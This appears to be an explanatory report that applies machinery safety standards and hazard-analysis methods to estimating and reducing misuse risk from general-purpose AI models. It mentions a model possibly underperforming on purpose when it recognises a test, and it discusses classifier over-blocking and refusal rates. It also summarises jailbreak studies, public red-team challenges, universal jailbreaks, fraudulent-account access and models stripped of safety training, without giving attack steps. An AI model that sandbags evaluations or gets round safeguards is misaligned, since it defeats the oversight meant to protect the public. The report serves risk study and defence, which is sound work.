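10⁹ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² × 10⁻¹ = 1

If a thousand people attempt a misuse, ten get past the safeguards and one succeeds, the developer still has to estimate the harm from that success to estimate the risk. Defrauding a family and cutting off a city's electricity would each count as one success, but the second would do far more harm.

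Developers know roughly how many users they have, but the other three numbers may be little better than guesses. If each of the three is equally likely to be right, ten times too high or ten times too low, there are 27 possible combinations.

| Successful misuses a year | Number of combinations |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 6 |
| 1 | 7 |
| 10 | 6 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1 |

The highest result is a million times the lowest. The middle result is still one event a year, but the average is about 51, and nearly three quarters of that average comes from the worst combination. A developer that multiplies its best guesses and reports "one event a year" therefore understates the number of events it should expect by a factor of about 50. If the best guesses were more likely to be right than the extremes, the average would be lower, but still above one.

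The table also assumes that the three errors are unrelated. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that most current risk models make this assumption, though it is rarely justified. A model with five factors has ten pairs that could be related, and one with ten factors has forty-five. In the example, the ten people who get past the safeguards are probably more skilled than the 990 who don't. If half of those ten succeed instead of a tenth, there are five events instead of one.

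### Why attackers aren't like slipping hands

If each of a thousand joiners independently has a 1 per cent chance of slipping this year, about ten will slip. Attackers, however, try again when they fail. If each prompt has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting past a safeguard, someone who tries a hundred times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A developer therefore can't use the share of prompts its filter stops as the share of people it stops.

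Attackers also share what works, and a trick that works on one copy of a model will usually work on every copy. If each of a thousand attackers has a separate 1 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards in a year, an average of ten will get through, and the number will nearly always be between 3 and 20. The average is the same if there is instead a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody publishes a trick that works for everyone. But in that case nobody gets through in 99 years out of 100, and all thousand do in the remaining year. With the same success rate as before, about a hundred of them would then cause harm.

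The average is the same in both cases, but the second is much harder to learn about from experience. A developer who watched for fifty years would more likely than not see nothing. A design fault in a saw also affects every saw of that model, but each injury requires someone's hand to be in the wrong place.

Good-faith misuse is easier to estimate because these users don't reword their questions to get a harmful answer. For the man who mistakes his chest pain for indigestion, a developer can count how often people describe such symptoms, test how often the model wrongly reassures them, and ask doctors how often a delay is fatal.

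### Trials with novices

Researchers run uplift studies to estimate how much a model changes the share of people who succeed at a task. Some people attempt the task with a model, others with only the internet, and the uplift is the difference between the two groups' success rates.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in a real laboratory, where 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work on tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 77 who could use leading models with their safety filters switched off, 4 (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6 per cent) who had only the internet.

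So few people finished that the trial couldn't show whether the models made a large difference. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with a model also tended to get further through the procedures before they stopped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

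*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on computer-based biology tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95 per cent range 2.63 to 6.87). Ten people without scientific backgrounds did the written tasks, alternating between working with and without models, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did the longer ones. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so these novices weren't getting the most out of them.

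A developer can't put 4.16 directly into the four-factor calculation, because answering questions correctly is only part of carrying out an attack. If a novice already has an even chance of planning an attack correctly, perfect advice on planning can at most double his overall chance of success. He would still have to obtain the materials and do the laboratory work. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, make a similar argument about biological weapons, but they expect automated laboratories and specialised design tools to weaken these physical barriers.

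Both trials tested models from around mid-2025, so they probably understate how much current models would help. They also can't show how many people would attempt such misuse, because the participants were volunteers doing what the researchers asked.

### Asking experts

Where data are missing, researchers ask experts for numerical estimates. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) defends this approach for AI on the grounds that many of the risks have no precedent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a similar approach to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants.

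In a Delphi study, experts give estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing or discussing the group's answers. The largest one cited here, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks over three rounds. They judged that 18 of the risks had a more than 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if nothing much changed. Five risks, including weapons and cyberattacks, would still exceed 10 per cent with practical countermeasures.

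The study counts very different events as catastrophes, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, so AI could cause a catastrophe by the financial measure just by raising that cost by a fifth. The survey is useful for ranking risks, but a developer couldn't get the probability of a particular misuse from it.

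### Quantitative models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked experts much narrower questions for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a report for SaferAI. It contains nine models of attacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes.

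An attacker has to complete several steps, so the chance of success is itself the product of the chances at each step. If an attack has five steps and an attacker who reaches any step has an 80 per cent chance of completing it, the attack succeeds about 33 per cent of the time.

Murray and colleagues first estimated every factor for attackers without useful AI, drawing on past cases and security reports. They then asked nine cybersecurity experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve certain tasks in two hacking tests. The experts considered ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. They gave their estimates, discussed them and then estimated again.

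Repeating this for all nine models would have taken too much of the experts' time, so Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security experts for the other eight. They compared the two methods on the ransomware model. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but some of their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts expected a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated ones, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

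Risk increased in seven of the nine models when attackers had the best AI of late 2025. It fell in the other two, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates and so left out some of the worst outcomes. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They see more value in comparing scenarios and showing experts where they disagree.

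They also left out two important factors: any new defence that potential victims adopt in response to AI, and the developer's own safeguards. Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers had full access to a model's abilities, because determined users could still get past the safeguards of leading models. In the four-factor example, the same assumption would raise the result from one event a year to a hundred.

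Anterola and colleagues used a similar method in July 2026 to estimate the harm from public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. They started from the $500 billion estimate for cybercrime, which has a 90 per cent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and calculated about $68 billion in additional harm a year. Phishing and other low-skill crime made up 73 per cent of this additional harm. If better defences offset all of that share, about $18 billion would remain.

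These figures depend heavily on the authors' own assumptions. The 73 per cent results from how they chose to divide the $500 billion among types of attack, and is not a finding about crime. They are more confident in one conclusion, that public access would add over $1 billion a year even at the low end of the range for cybercrime. They gave no figure for biological weapons because there are too few past attacks to check one against.

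Estimates of the risk of cyber misuse may also become harder to check. Jackson and colleagues expect that, as AI becomes an ordinary part of attacks, researchers will find it harder to tell what attackers would have achieved without it.

### Tolerable risk in machinery

Someone still has to decide whether the estimated risk is acceptable. In the drafts of ISO 12100, the test is tolerable risk, meaning a level of risk that society accepts. According to ISO, this level must at least satisfy the law, and is usually the point where further feasible measures or spending would not reduce the risk significantly.

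ISO gives no number for this point. The designer applies the three-step method and then checks several conditions, including whether the new measures have created hazards and whether users know about the remaining risks. If householders might use a saw built for joiners, the designer also has to consider what could happen to them.

Apart from the doubts about its place in EU law, the concept has a fairness problem. The maker judges how much risk society accepts and saves money if it stops reducing the risk early, while the joiner who uses the saw suffers any injury. However, every useful saw leaves some risk, so designers need some way to decide when to stop reducing it.

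This approach would be harder to apply to a general-purpose model. A joiner can see the saw blade and is paid to work near it, but a family that loses its savings to a gang misusing the model never agreed to that risk. People also agree less about which risks from AI are worth accepting.

Machine makers can sometimes compare a new machine with an older one. ISO allows this only if the older machine follows the relevant type C standard and the two machines have comparable uses, foreseeable misuse and hazards. Even then, the maker has to assess the differences, such as those between a band saw for wood and one for meat. AI developers have no type C standard on which to base such a comparison. If a developer accepted each new model because it was only 10 per cent riskier than the last, the risk would more than double after eight models.

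### Capability thresholds and risk tiers

AI developers mostly judge whether a risk is acceptable by what a model can do. OpenAI's 2025 framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High for cyberattacks if, for example, it can automate an entire operation against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The EU's Code of Practice similarly asks developers to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached.

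A threshold has a practical advantage over the four-factor calculation because a developer can test a model's abilities before release without guessing how many people will try to misuse it.

But as Jackson and colleagues point out, the result doesn't measure risk. A model with a hundred carefully checked users reaches the same threshold as an identical model with a billion anonymous ones. The threshold also doesn't show whether the safeguards it triggers are strong enough, because nobody has estimated how much risk they need to remove.

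The wording of a risk threshold can be too vague to apply. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 that many existing models would cross its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons on a literal reading. The company revised the threshold the following month.

Numerical thresholds have a different problem, because small trials give uncertain results. Anthropic used a twofold uplift as a warning sign in its trials on biological weapons. Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 and Opus 4.5 scored 1.97, while Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than its predecessor. Anterola and colleagues note that the samples were small and the scores had no published error ranges, so these differences may be due to chance. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and perform worse than it could.

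When test results are unclear, developers can act as if a model has crossed the threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This is cautious, but it makes the threshold less informative, since outsiders can't tell a dangerous model from one the company couldn't show was safe.

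Thresholds also differ between companies. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI classified it as High. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum, under which any model that reliably shows a non-zero success rate on this test would need stronger safeguards. The test would have to fix the amount of computing power, because models got further when they had more. It would also need enough attempts, since 2 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate from 3 to 56 per cent.

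A per-incident limit, such as OpenAI's $1 billion, can also miss harm that builds up from small crimes, which account for most of the added harm in Anterola and colleagues' calculation. A model could add tens of billions of dollars a year to the cost of fraud without any single fraud coming near that limit.

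## Designing against misuse and bypassed safeguards

If a risk is too high, the designer has to reduce it in a fixed order that ISO calls the three-step method: safe design first, then safeguards, then information for users. The European Union's Machinery Regulation makes the same order a legal requirement for manufacturers who sell in Europe.

### The three steps on a bench saw

In the first step, the designer changes the machine itself to remove or reduce a hazard. ISO notes that only this step can eliminate a hazard. A saw has to keep its blade, but the designer can still make it less dangerous to use. ISO's suggestions include slower or lighter moving parts, gaps too narrow for a finger, and adjustment points outside the danger zone. On a saw, the crank that raises the blade could go on the front of the cabinet, so that nobody reaches past the teeth to turn it. A motorised feed would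 keep hands even further away, although ISO warns that feeders can trap people who are clearing a fault.

Guards and protective devices come second. If nobody needs to reach a part during normal work, ISO requires a fixed guard, such as a panel over the drive belt, that comes off only with a tool. The top of the blade is harder to protect because boards must reach it. The Regulation calls for an adjustable guard there, and for an automatic brake if someone could touch the blade while it is slowing down.

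The maker describes any remaining risk in the manual, the warning signs and the training advice. ISO does not let a maker use this information in place of a design measure or a guard, and training can't replace a practicable guard either. For example, a saw maker can't leave off the guard and print "keep hands clear" on the table instead.

The order reflects how much each measure depends on the user. A narrow gap keeps fingers out whether or not the operator is paying attention. A guard works until somebody removes it, and a warning works only if people read, remember and obey it.

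### How often people remove saw guards

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), an American regulator, interviewed 200 owners of saws with a newer "modular" guard, designed to get in the way less. According to CPSC (2016), 80 per cent said some circumstances require removing the guard, and 31 per cent removed it often or always. Experienced owners removed it more often than beginners, which suggests that practice with a saw doesn't stop people from removing the guard. The owners were volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for everyone.

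American hospitals treated an estimated 26,500 blade injuries from table saws in 2017. The guard was not in use in 89 per cent of them, according to Consumer Reports' *Consumer Comments on CPSC Table Saw Special Study* (2019). That figure doesn't show how well guards work unless we also know how often people run their saws without one. If they did so half the time, the injury rate without a guard would be about eight times the rate with one, but if they did so 89 per cent of the time, the two rates would be equal.

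A less annoying guard may help. The regulator's staff estimated that the risk was about seven times higher on saws with the traditional guard than on saws with the modular one, according to Product Safety Letter. The staff qualified the estimate with "if correct", and *Table Saw Update 2019* (Pollitzer and Kim, 2019) reports their request for a follow-up study. Part of the difference might arise because, for example, owners of older saws use them more.

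Another approach is a safeguard that still works when the guard is off. One company sells saws that jam a brake into the blade when the blade touches skin. The Power Tool Institute, an industry body that represents other brands, reports in *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule* that the smallest cost $899, compared with $150 to $400 for similar saws without the brake. CPSC, the regulator, had provisionally concluded in its 2017 proposed rule, *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws*, that modular guards and riving knives were not enough.

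### Bypassing as foreseeable misuse

Under machinery standards, designers should expect people to remove guards. ISO 14119 covers interlocks, the switches that stop a machine when someone opens a guard. It defines defeat as a reasonably foreseeable action that disables or bypasses an interlock, by hand or with readily available objects such as coins, adhesive tape and ordinary screwdrivers.

The 2025 draft of ISO 12100 requires the designer to estimate the incentive to defeat a protective measure. To do so, the designer considers whether the measure slows production, is awkward to use, seems pointless to the operator or prevents a task altogether. An unreliable guard also invites defeat, because an operator whose machine keeps stopping for no reason will look for a way to prevent the stops.

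German accident insurers studied the bypassing of protective devices on machines between 2003 and 2005. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) describes two questionnaires, one for about a thousand safety experts and one for a close study of about 200 machines. The experts estimated that companies had defeated 14 per cent of protective devices permanently and another 23 per cent temporarily (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006, *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*). The total of 37 per cent became well known, though a press release from DGUV, the insurers' umbrella body, applies it to machines instead of devices, which isn't equivalent because one machine can have several devices.

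Operators bypassed safeguards mostly for practical reasons. Some machines had operating modes that nobody could use without defeating a safeguard, and others blocked the operator's view of the work. Operators also rated the added danger much lower than inspectors did, and often suffered no consequences for tampering. According to DGUV, most of the machines were recent, so old equipment wasn't the main explanation. DGUV also reports that most carried the CE mark, the maker's declaration that a product meets EU law, but a later paper puts that share at half. Some suppliers had explained how to bypass the safeguards and provided the tools.

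DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports the results of a newer survey, which ran from 2020 to 2022 and had 839 respondents, most of them safety professionals.

| | 2003–2005, metalworking | 2020–2022, all sectors | 2020–2022, wood and metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeated permanently | 14% of devices | 10% of machines | Not given |
| Defeated temporarily | 23% of devices | 17.2% of machines | Not given |
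| Total | 37% of devices | 27.2% of machines | 39.6% of machines |

More than half of the respondents thought that defeating safeguards had become less common over ten years. The overall figures also seem to show a decline, but the older survey covered only metalworking, and the most comparable figure in the newer survey is no lower. Both surveys collected estimates, so a small change would mean little.

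People defeated safeguards most often while finding and clearing faults, which 63 per cent of respondents mentioned, followed by setting up and repairs. Half knew of a case in their company that a manager had known about. Where managers tolerated the practice, respondents estimated that it affected 33 per cent of machines, compared with 23 per cent elsewhere, and were twice as likely to report a resulting accident. Managers' tolerance may not fully explain these differences, since a company with badly designed machines has more reason to tolerate defeated safeguards. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) attributes about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany to defeated safeguards.

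### Scoring the incentive

An annex to ISO 14119 gives designers a method for identifying incentives to bypass safeguards before operators do. IFA, the accident insurers' research institute, developed the method and explains it in *A new app* (2018). For each safeguard, the designer lists every task and checks whether the machine's current mode permits it and whether the operator can do it with the safeguard working. The designer then scores what the operator would gain without the safeguard. *Stop manipulation* (2020), a poster from the safety equipment maker Pilz, includes a version of the form on which the possible gains include speed, a better view and less physical effort, each scored as none (0), minor (+) or substantial (++).

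Here is a shortened form for the guard over a saw blade, with invented scores.

| Task | Possible with the guard on? | Faster without it | Better view without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting a board in two | Yes | 0 | + |
| Making trial cuts while adjusting the saw | Yes | ++ | + |
| Cutting a groove part of the way through a board | No | Not scored | Not scored |

Any plus sign indicates an incentive. A "no" is more serious, because under IFA's rule it makes the machine unsafe whatever the scores are. The maker could supply a second kind of guard for grooves.

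The designer next removes the incentive to bypass the safeguard, by changing the design or adding another operating mode, and only then makes the safeguard harder to bypass. The Machinery Regulation allows a mode in which the machine runs with a guard off, but normally only if all other modes are disabled, the machine moves only while the operator holds a control, it runs under reduced risk, and touching a sensor can't start it. The maker can also reserve certain functions for certain operators.

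Five safety practitioners in Quebec tried an expanded version of the method on 18 machines and gave it an overall satisfaction score of 82 per cent, according to *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020). The trial shows that people can use such a form in a working factory, but it does not show that using the form reduces bypassing.

### AI measures in the same order

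GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) groups current practice under five headings: filtering training data, further training, monitoring, access control, and evaluation before release. The first four are ways of reducing risk, and evaluation helps a developer decide which of them it needs.

| Step | Bench saw | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | Crank away from the blade | Dangerous material left out of the training data; an agent with no access to payments |
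| Safeguards | Guard and brake | Trained refusals, classifiers, monitoring, access control |
| Information for users | Manual and warning signs | Usage policy and warnings in answers |

Refusals are the hardest measure to classify as either safe design or a guard. Training a model to refuse certain requests resembles safe design because it changes the model itself, and GovAI counts it as a model-level measure. But the ability usually remains, and someone who gets past the refusal can use it, so a refusal is more like a guard on a saw than a smaller blade.

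### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The closest a developer can come to removing a hazard from a model is to keep dangerous material out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text relevant to biological weapons and trained several fairly small models from scratch on the rest. When the researchers then trained these models further on the kind of text they had removed, the models resisted learning it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times as well as models protected by earlier methods. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

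However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, for instance through a search tool. An integrator that connects a filtered model to the web could therefore restore part of the hazard without knowing that the developer had removed it.

Anthropic reported a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). Filtering lowered a model's score on a test of knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Since guessing would score 25 per cent, this cut the model's margin over chance by about a third. Larger models may also infer some of the missing facts from the ordinary science needed for other purposes.

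### When one ability serves good and bad uses

Filtering suits narrow knowledge that few honest people need, but not an ability such as finding software flaws, because the company fixing a flaw and the criminal exploiting it both have to find it first.

The saw brake can stop the blade for a finger but not for a board because skin conducts electricity much better than dry wood. A request for a fake bank message has no similar physical property that differs depending on whether it comes from a gang or a fraud trainer.

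ISO's first step, safe design, includes reducing a hazard as well as eliminating it, so designers have options even when they can't remove the hazard. A saw designer who can't remove the blade can limit how far it sticks up. A company that builds a payment agent could let it prepare payments but not send them, or cap the amount it can send in a day. The underlying model is just as capable, but the same mistake can do less damage in this product, and a stranger who tricks the agent can't make it use a function it lacks. Safe design for a shared ability therefore happens mostly in the product, and it doesn't protect against someone who uses the same model elsewhere.

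### Classifiers and independent tests

A classifier is a separate program that blocks requests and answers flagged as harmful. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated attacks from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. They also increased the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power used by 23.7 per cent. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration in February 2025, four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels.

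In January 2026, Anthropic described a new version that reduced these drawbacks, adding about 1 per cent to the computation required and refusing 0.05 per cent of ordinary requests. Testers who spent 1,700 hours attacking it found one serious weakness.

The developer ran those tests itself. Britain's AI Security Institute, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), said it had found "universal jailbreaks", bypasses that work across many harmful requests, in every system it had tested. But they had become harder to find. For biological misuse, its experts needed about 10 minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. Seven hours of work might deter an amateur, unless someone else shared a bypass, but it wouldn't deter a well-funded group.

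Clifford concludes in *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview for policymakers, that none of the available methods is wholly reliable. Developers therefore combine them, and according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some are trying to turn tests of the combination into estimates of residual risk. If a classifier misses 4 per cent of attacks and a monitor misses 50 per cent of attacks, 2 per cent get past both only if the two fail independently. ISO warns machine designers about common cause failures, where one cause disables several protections at once. The same could happen with AI safeguards, because a request that looks harmless to a classifier may also look harmless to a monitor.

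### Monitoring and access control

Monitoring often catches misuse only after it has begun. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed the Chinese state-sponsored group described earlier, then spent ten days investigating, banning accounts and informing victims. By then the group had broken into a small number of organisations. Anthropic's response was more like an inspector shutting down a workshop after finding a guard missing than a saw brake, which acts within milliseconds. Monitoring still protects the people who would have been the next victims, but it requires the developer to examine some of what its honest customers write.

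Anterola and colleagues' estimate of the harm from public access to one very capable model gives a rough idea of how much harm access control could prevent if it held, but it doesn't always hold. Anthropic, which doesn't offer Claude in China, reported in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model. They wanted the answers to train their own models. The NCSC has also reported illegally resold access, which gets around the same kind of control.

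Identity checks also take up honest users' time, and some of those users will fail them. A small charity may need help with its software flaws as much as a bank does but have no one who can prove a background in security.

### Published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the developer's classifiers, monitoring and account checks don't cover the copies other people run. Those copies keep the refusals trained into the weights, but people who want to remove them can soon do so. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, counted more than 8,000 online repositories of models altered to weaken their safety training. On average, unmodified models complied with 19 per cent of unsafe requests in tests, and modified models complied with 80 per cent.

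The second step therefore offers almost no protection against users who mean harm. An honest integrator can add its own classifier to a published model, but a criminal won't. The developer has to rely on what it left out in the first step, which is why O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models against further training.

A developer can assess a model as if its safeguards had already been removed. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version stayed below its High threshold. Machine designers do something similar when they estimate a saw's risk without the sensor that is supposed to stop it. If the model can't cause serious harm without safeguards, losing them matters much less, and publication lets outside researchers study the model and small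 companies adapt it. But the developer can't recall the weights if its assessment is wrong.

### Over-blocking as a reason to evade

When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that a very accurate classifier blocks can be harmless. Suppose ten of every million requests are harmful, and a classifier blocks 95 per cent of those and 0.05 per cent of the rest. For every million requests, it will block nine or ten harmful ones and about 500 harmless ones, so roughly 98 per cent of the requests it blocks are harmless.

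The people who sent those requests have the same incentive to bypass the safeguard as an operator whose guard hides the cutting line. They can reword the question, switch to another company's chatbot or download an altered model with no refusals at all. The German insurers measured how often this happens with machines, but nobody seems to have done so for chatbots, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The machinery surveys make it hard to believe that the effect is zero, and criminals can also use the tricks that honest users share with each other.

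IFA's questions transfer to a chatbot fairly well, at least for users in good faith.

| User | Possible without evading the safeguard? | What the designer can do |
|---|---|---|
| A novelist who wants a scene about a burglary | Yes, after several refusals | Block fewer harmless requests |
| A trainer who needs a fake bank message for a course | No | Offer a checked account for this work |
| A gang that wants the same message | No, as the designer intended | Make evasion harder and watch for it |

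Under IFA's rule, the safeguard is badly designed if the trainer answers "no", but a "no" from the gang means that it works. The designer can remove only the trainer's incentive to bypass the safeguard. This is still worth doing because the remaining attempts are easier to notice when fewer honest people are trying to get round it.

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to give as much safe help as it can with a doubtful request instead of either complying fully or refusing, much as an adjustable guard exposes only the part of the blade needed for the cut. In February 2026, the company began removing some obstacles to defensive work for security professionals who verify their identity, which resembles the Machinery Regulation's option of reserving functions for certain operators. GovAI's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* also recommends that developers and governments avoid interfering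 too much with beneficial uses.

### Usage policies and warnings

Usage policies and warnings belong in the third step. They are easy to add, and they can help users who act in good faith, such as the clerk with the customers' records.

In medicine, though, warnings have become rarer. For *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put medical questions to language models released over several years. The share of answers containing a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3 per cent in 2022 to under 1 per cent in 2025. The study didn't test whether users heed disclaimers. People who see the same sentence under every answer probably stop reading it.

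Under ISO's rule, a disclaimer can't replace a better design. If a chatbot tells a man with chest pain that he probably has indigestion, adding a line that advises him to consult a doctor doesn't correct the wrong answer. The developer could train the model to ask about his other symptoms and, if they might mean a heart attack, to tell him first to call an ambulance. This first-step measure would protect him even if he never reads warnings.

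## What a hazard identification procedure for frontier models would contain

Safety engineers have three well-known methods for searching systematically for hazards, and researchers have begun to try them on AI.

One example is an office assistant, an agent that can read its user's email, send messages from the user's account, open web pages and submit forms on them. It has no payment tool.

### Failures, deviations and unsafe actions

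In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which dates from the 1940s, a team goes through a system part by part, or a process step by step, and asks how each could fail. For each failure, the team records the effect, the cause and the means of detection. It then scores severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the three scores.

Suppose the assistant tells colleagues that a meeting has changed and reveals the private reason. A team might score this 7 for severity, 4 for likelihood and 8 for difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to get 224. Ranking failures this way can mislead, because a deadly failure that is rare and easy to notice might score 10 × 1 × 2 = 20, less than a trivial one at 3 × 4 × 2 = 24.

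Khlaaf considers FMEA unsuitable for AI because the method assumes that parts fail at random. An engineer can measure how often a bearing wears out, but a software fault comes from the design and stays until somebody corrects it. FMEA also has trouble with misuse, since harm can occur when nothing has failed. If a gang uses the assistant to deceive thousands of strangers, every part may be working as designed. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a version of FMEA for AI that adds causes such as attackers and poor organisation, but this version still starts from failures.

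In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team looks for deviations from the intended operation, using guide words like those that car makers apply to drivers. As *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) explains, the team divides the system into functions, lists the attributes of each, and combines each attribute with the guide words. Here are some results for the assistant's messages about a changed meeting.

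| Guide word | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| No | Never sends the message, so a client turns up to an empty room |
| More | Sends the same message 400 times |
| As well as | Includes the private reason for the change |
| Part of | Leaves out one of the people invited |
| Other than | Writes to the wrong Bob |
| Early | Sends the message before the user has agreed to the new time |

The results depend on the team and on a clear boundary. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns that the results become questionable when the boundary is too wide, and that the number of deviations can grow very quickly. Increasing the assistant's tools from four to fourteen would raise the number of pairs that might interact badly from six to 91.

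*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes the four steps of system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). In the first, the team identifies what people could lose, such as a user's privacy, and the hazards that could lead to those losses. In the second, it draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback they receive. In this case, the user instructs the assistant and approves its drafts, and the assistant operates the email account and the browser.

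The team next looks for unsafe control actions. It asks what would happen if a controller failed to take an action, took it in the wrong circumstances, took it too early or too late, or continued it for too long or stopped too soon. For example, it is unsafe for the user to approve a draft that reveals something private. In the last step, the team looks for reasons this might happen. The assistant may have shown the user forty drafts at once, or the user may believe that the assistant has already removed anything private.

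Of the three methods, STPA is the best suited to identifying misuse because its diagram includes the user, who can make mistakes even when the software works.

### Trials on AI systems

*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI assessed Codex, a model that writes computer code. Engineers normally know roughly what a new machine can do when they start a risk assessment, but nobody yet knew this about Codex, so OpenAI tested its abilities before looking for hazards. Codex could handle two or three related variables in a program but struggled with four or more.

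Khlaaf and colleagues then searched six groups of hazard sources, including the model's applications, its alignment with users' intentions, and its economic effects. They rated each hazard's severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and its probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable). In one published entry, they rated the use of Codex to help build weapons 1E because Codex could write only small, tightly specified programs. They warned that the risk might grow as the model advanced, and planned to keep testing its abilities. Later models have passed that limit, so the rating no longer holds for them.

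The following year, Khlaaf argued that this framework did not make clear how to cover many applications, and that its hazard sources were too general for a systematic search. A heading such as "human health" gives a team an area to examine but no specific questions to ask about it.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, asked 30 people who work on AI's social and ethical risks at six companies for their first impressions of FMEA and STPA. The interviewees liked the structure, but questioned how either method would work for a model with many applications or no defined application. They also weren't sure they could find every failure. One product manager thought the methods were so far from the industry's engineering culture that companies would need to hire "an entirely new type of person".

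In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) then tried both methods themselves, analysing a text-to-image tool at three stages.

| Stage | Failure modes found with FMEA | Unsafe actions found with STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters | 14 | 16 |
| A filmmaker's use of the tool | 11 | 9 |

Each of the six analyses took the lead author 10 to 12 hours and required no detailed knowledge of the model. One finding was that a filter meant to remove foreign words might also remove new English words used by particular social groups. STPA also identified problems between teams, such as one team sending its filter requirements too late for another to use them.

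The short lists for the last stage don't show that use is safer. Rismani and colleagues examined only three of the seven steps in the filmmaker's work. They also assumed the filmmaker was making a video for a client, so they had little reason to consider someone using the tool for blackmail. They compared their findings with published research, but acknowledged that it is hard to validate predictions of failures that haven't happened.

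In their 2024 study, Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to image tools again, and to two medical systems. One of the medical systems warns doctors of infections in premature babies. An audit of that model alone might show acceptable accuracy, but a doctor who trusts it too much could still make a wrong diagnosis. For the image tools, the researchers found "use of the demo" too vague as a boundary, so they drew it around making and publishing one particular output. They also added a cause of harm that traditional STPA doesn't usually consider, that a system's abilities may change faster than its safeguards.

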